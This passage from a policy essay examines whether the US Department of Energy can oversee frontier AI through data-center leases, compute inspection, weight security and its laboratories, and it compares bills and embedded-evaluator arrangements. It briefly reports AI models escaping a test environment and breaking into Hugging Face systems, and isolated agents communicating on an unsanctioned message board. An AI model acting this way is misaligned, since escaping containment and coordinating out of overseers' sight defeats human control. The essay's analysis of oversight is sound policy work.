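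A commercial campus is harder to protect because it has to stay connected. If a building only trained models, its operator could limit outgoing data to, say, one megabit per second, and sending out the one-terabyte file would take about three months. OpenAI also plans to serve customers from Portsmouth, so it could not limit the whole campus so tightly. But it could separate the training buildings from those that serve customers, and the laboratories could help design and test the separation.

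The laboratories would have more trouble applying their personnel security rules to frontier AI. Many AI researchers are foreign citizens who could not easily get an American security clearance. If DOE required one for everyone who worked with model weights, leading developers would probably train their models elsewhere.

### Counting computation, and knowing what it is for

In principle, an inspector can estimate the total computation *C* in a training run from the number of chips *N*, the useful operations each performs per second *R*, and the running time *t*:

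C = N × R × t

The number of chips at a site is fairly easy to estimate from its power supply. At the 2.8 kilowatts per chip in Nvidia's estimate, the first 800 megawatts at Portsmouth would power about 286,000 chips. If each sustained 2 petaflops, an assumed figure equal to 4 percent of a Vera Rubin chip's 4-bit peak, the campus could perform 10^26 operations, the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold, in about two days. The threshold would be a poor guide to what to inspect, because the campus could cross it about 180 times a year.

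The purpose of the computing is much harder to determine from outside. The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or generate data for later training. Power use offers some clues, since a large training run can make thousands of chips start and stop together, while customer demand tends to rise and fall over the day. But running several kinds of work at once, or smoothing power use with batteries, could hide these patterns.

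The laboratories have useful experience with measurement and inspection. They track node-hours for each project on their supercomputers, and several have spent decades developing seals, cameras and sensors for international nuclear inspections. But they can see which jobs are running on their own machines because they control the scheduling software. At a leased campus, they would have to get job records from the tenant or install monitoring equipment that the tenant accepted.

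Even perfect records of the computing would not show what a model is learning, so evaluators need to test versions of the model during training and read logs of its actions. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, by the evaluator METR (2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. An inspector walking through the data center would not have noticed either incident.

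### What a lease could require

As a landlord, DOE could require some of this oversight in its leases without waiting for Congress. Trump's permitting order dropped Biden's terms on model weights and evaluations, but it does not forbid DOE from negotiating similar ones.

A practical lease could let DOE inspect the chips and power meters, set a security standard for model weights, and require notice before any training run above an agreed size. The tenant would have to pass these conditions on to any AI company renting the space. DOE would also need penalties milder than eviction, because it would almost never shut down a campus worth tens of billions of dollars over a late report.

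None of the terms that DOE has published for Portsmouth, Paducah or Savannah River requires these things. DOE's *CX-270956* (2026) describes a phased lease at Portsmouth for an AI and cloud campus but does not mention AI oversight. NNSA said any agreement at Savannah River is subject to "safety and security evaluations", which it did not define. Because the site still handles nuclear material, these evaluations may be more about protecting the site from the tenant than protecting the tenant's models. The full leases could contain stronger terms than those DOE has made public.

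DOE has probably missed its best chance to require inspections at Portsmouth, where most of the planned buildings are on private land. It has a better opportunity at Paducah and Savannah River, where leases were still under negotiation as of the latest announcements. But developers can build on private land instead, and DOE is behind its own schedule and eager to sign deals. That leaves it in a weak position to insist on inspections that other landlords do not ask for.

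### When one department promotes and polices a technology

DOE wants the data centers and the Genesis Mission to succeed, and it depends on AI companies for both. OpenAI, for example, supplies models to the laboratories, and its data center developer at Portsmouth has promised to help pay for DOE's cleanup. If DOE found a serious problem with an OpenAI model and acted on it, the department could lose research tools, cleanup money and a prominent project.

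DOE's history includes a warning about having one agency both promote and regulate a technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of DOE, responsible for both promoting civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety. Critics came to believe that the commission put the industry's growth first. In hearings on emergency reactor cooling in the early 1970s, engineers from the commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted its safety criteria.

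Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. It gave safety and licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and moved the laboratories, research and weapons work to another agency, which became part of DOE in 1977. DOE therefore inherited the part of the commission that Congress decided should not regulate the nuclear industry. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would combine promotion and enforcement again, this time for AI.

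The comparison has limits, because DOE did not invent modern AI and its laboratories buy AI services from companies that would do well without the laboratories' business. The bill would also start with a testing program, with fines for refusing to take part, and DOE could not license or ban models. Still, the bill would ask DOE to recommend permanent rules for an industry whose data centers the department is trying to attract, a problem close to the one Congress tried to fix in 1974.

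Moving the work to Commerce would not remove the conflict, because the department's center for the work, CAISSI, is also supposed to help the industry. Its duties include testing models, opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation and ensuring American dominance in international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

### Whether anyone else has the expertise

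Supporters of a DOE program can reply that the government has nowhere else to put it, and for nuclear weapons they are largely right. The people who can judge whether a model has revealed an important design secret work mostly at NNSA and its three weapons laboratories, which also have computers for testing models against classified information. A new agency would need years to build anything similar and would probably have to hire the same people.

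The argument is much weaker for other risks. The NSA has deep expertise in cyberattacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists several research centers outside DOE with secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The laboratories have no special claim to expertise on deceptive AI either, since AI companies and nonprofits do much of that research.

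The Federation's paper also objects that the June order lets the NSA's director both set the standard for a covered model and decide which models meet it. It recommends that outside research centers assess the models and that federal agencies make the final decision. The same division would work for DOE. Its laboratories could test models for nuclear risk and report to a separate regulator that decides what to do. In a somewhat similar arrangement, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already pays DOE's laboratories for technical research but makes its own licensing decisions.

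To rely on the laboratories, a regulator would need its own contracts with them, a right to see their results before DOE edited them, and enough technical staff to notice when an answer was incomplete.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, two leading developers accepted closer outside scrutiny than any published DOE lease requires. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (2026) announced that six METR staff had access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI (2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with an agreed scope. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

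Evaluators embedded in a company can learn things that a landlord with access to the building cannot, such as how a model behaved during training and what worried the staff. But they are there by agreement with the company and have no power to stop a training run.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to have that power. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside frontier developers' laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry shaping regulation to suit itself. Anthropic could indeed afford to comply more easily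 than a small competitor could, but that is a better argument for exempting small developers than for having no rules.

The table compares these arrangements with the government's own programs and the bills in Congress, including the AI Kill Switch Act, a July 2026 House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a dangerous model.

| Arrangement | Mandatory for developers? | Strongest power | Role for DOE |
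|---|---|---|---|
| Joint testing with Commerce | No | Testing before release | Leads nuclear and radiological tests |
| June 2026 executive order | No | Early access for up to 30 days | Not named |
| Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Yes | Fines and a release ban for not taking part | Runs the whole program |
| ATOMIC Act (bill) | Yes | Nuclear-risk testing | NNSA runs the program |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Yes | Orders to slow or shut down a model | Homeland Security decides, after consulting Commerce and the intelligence director |
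| Embedded evaluators | No | Access to internal work, and publication | None so far; could add classified nuclear tests |
| Amodei's proposal | Yes | Blocking risky training | Could test for nuclear risk on a regulator's behalf |

DOE could help embedded evaluators fairly easily. METR would normally have no access to classified weapons data, so NNSA could test models for nuclear risks and give METR an unclassified summary. Anthropic and NNSA have already shown, with the classifier, that they can share useful results without revealing secrets.

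The laboratories would have to do more under Amodei's proposal. A regulator deciding whether to stop a training run would need results during the run, and each day of delay on a large cluster could cost the developer millions of dollars. NNSA would have to test several versions of a model in quick succession, possibly for more than one developer at a time. Its staff could probably do the analysis, but the department would first have to pay for the faster testing systems that NNSA still lacked when its modernization project began.
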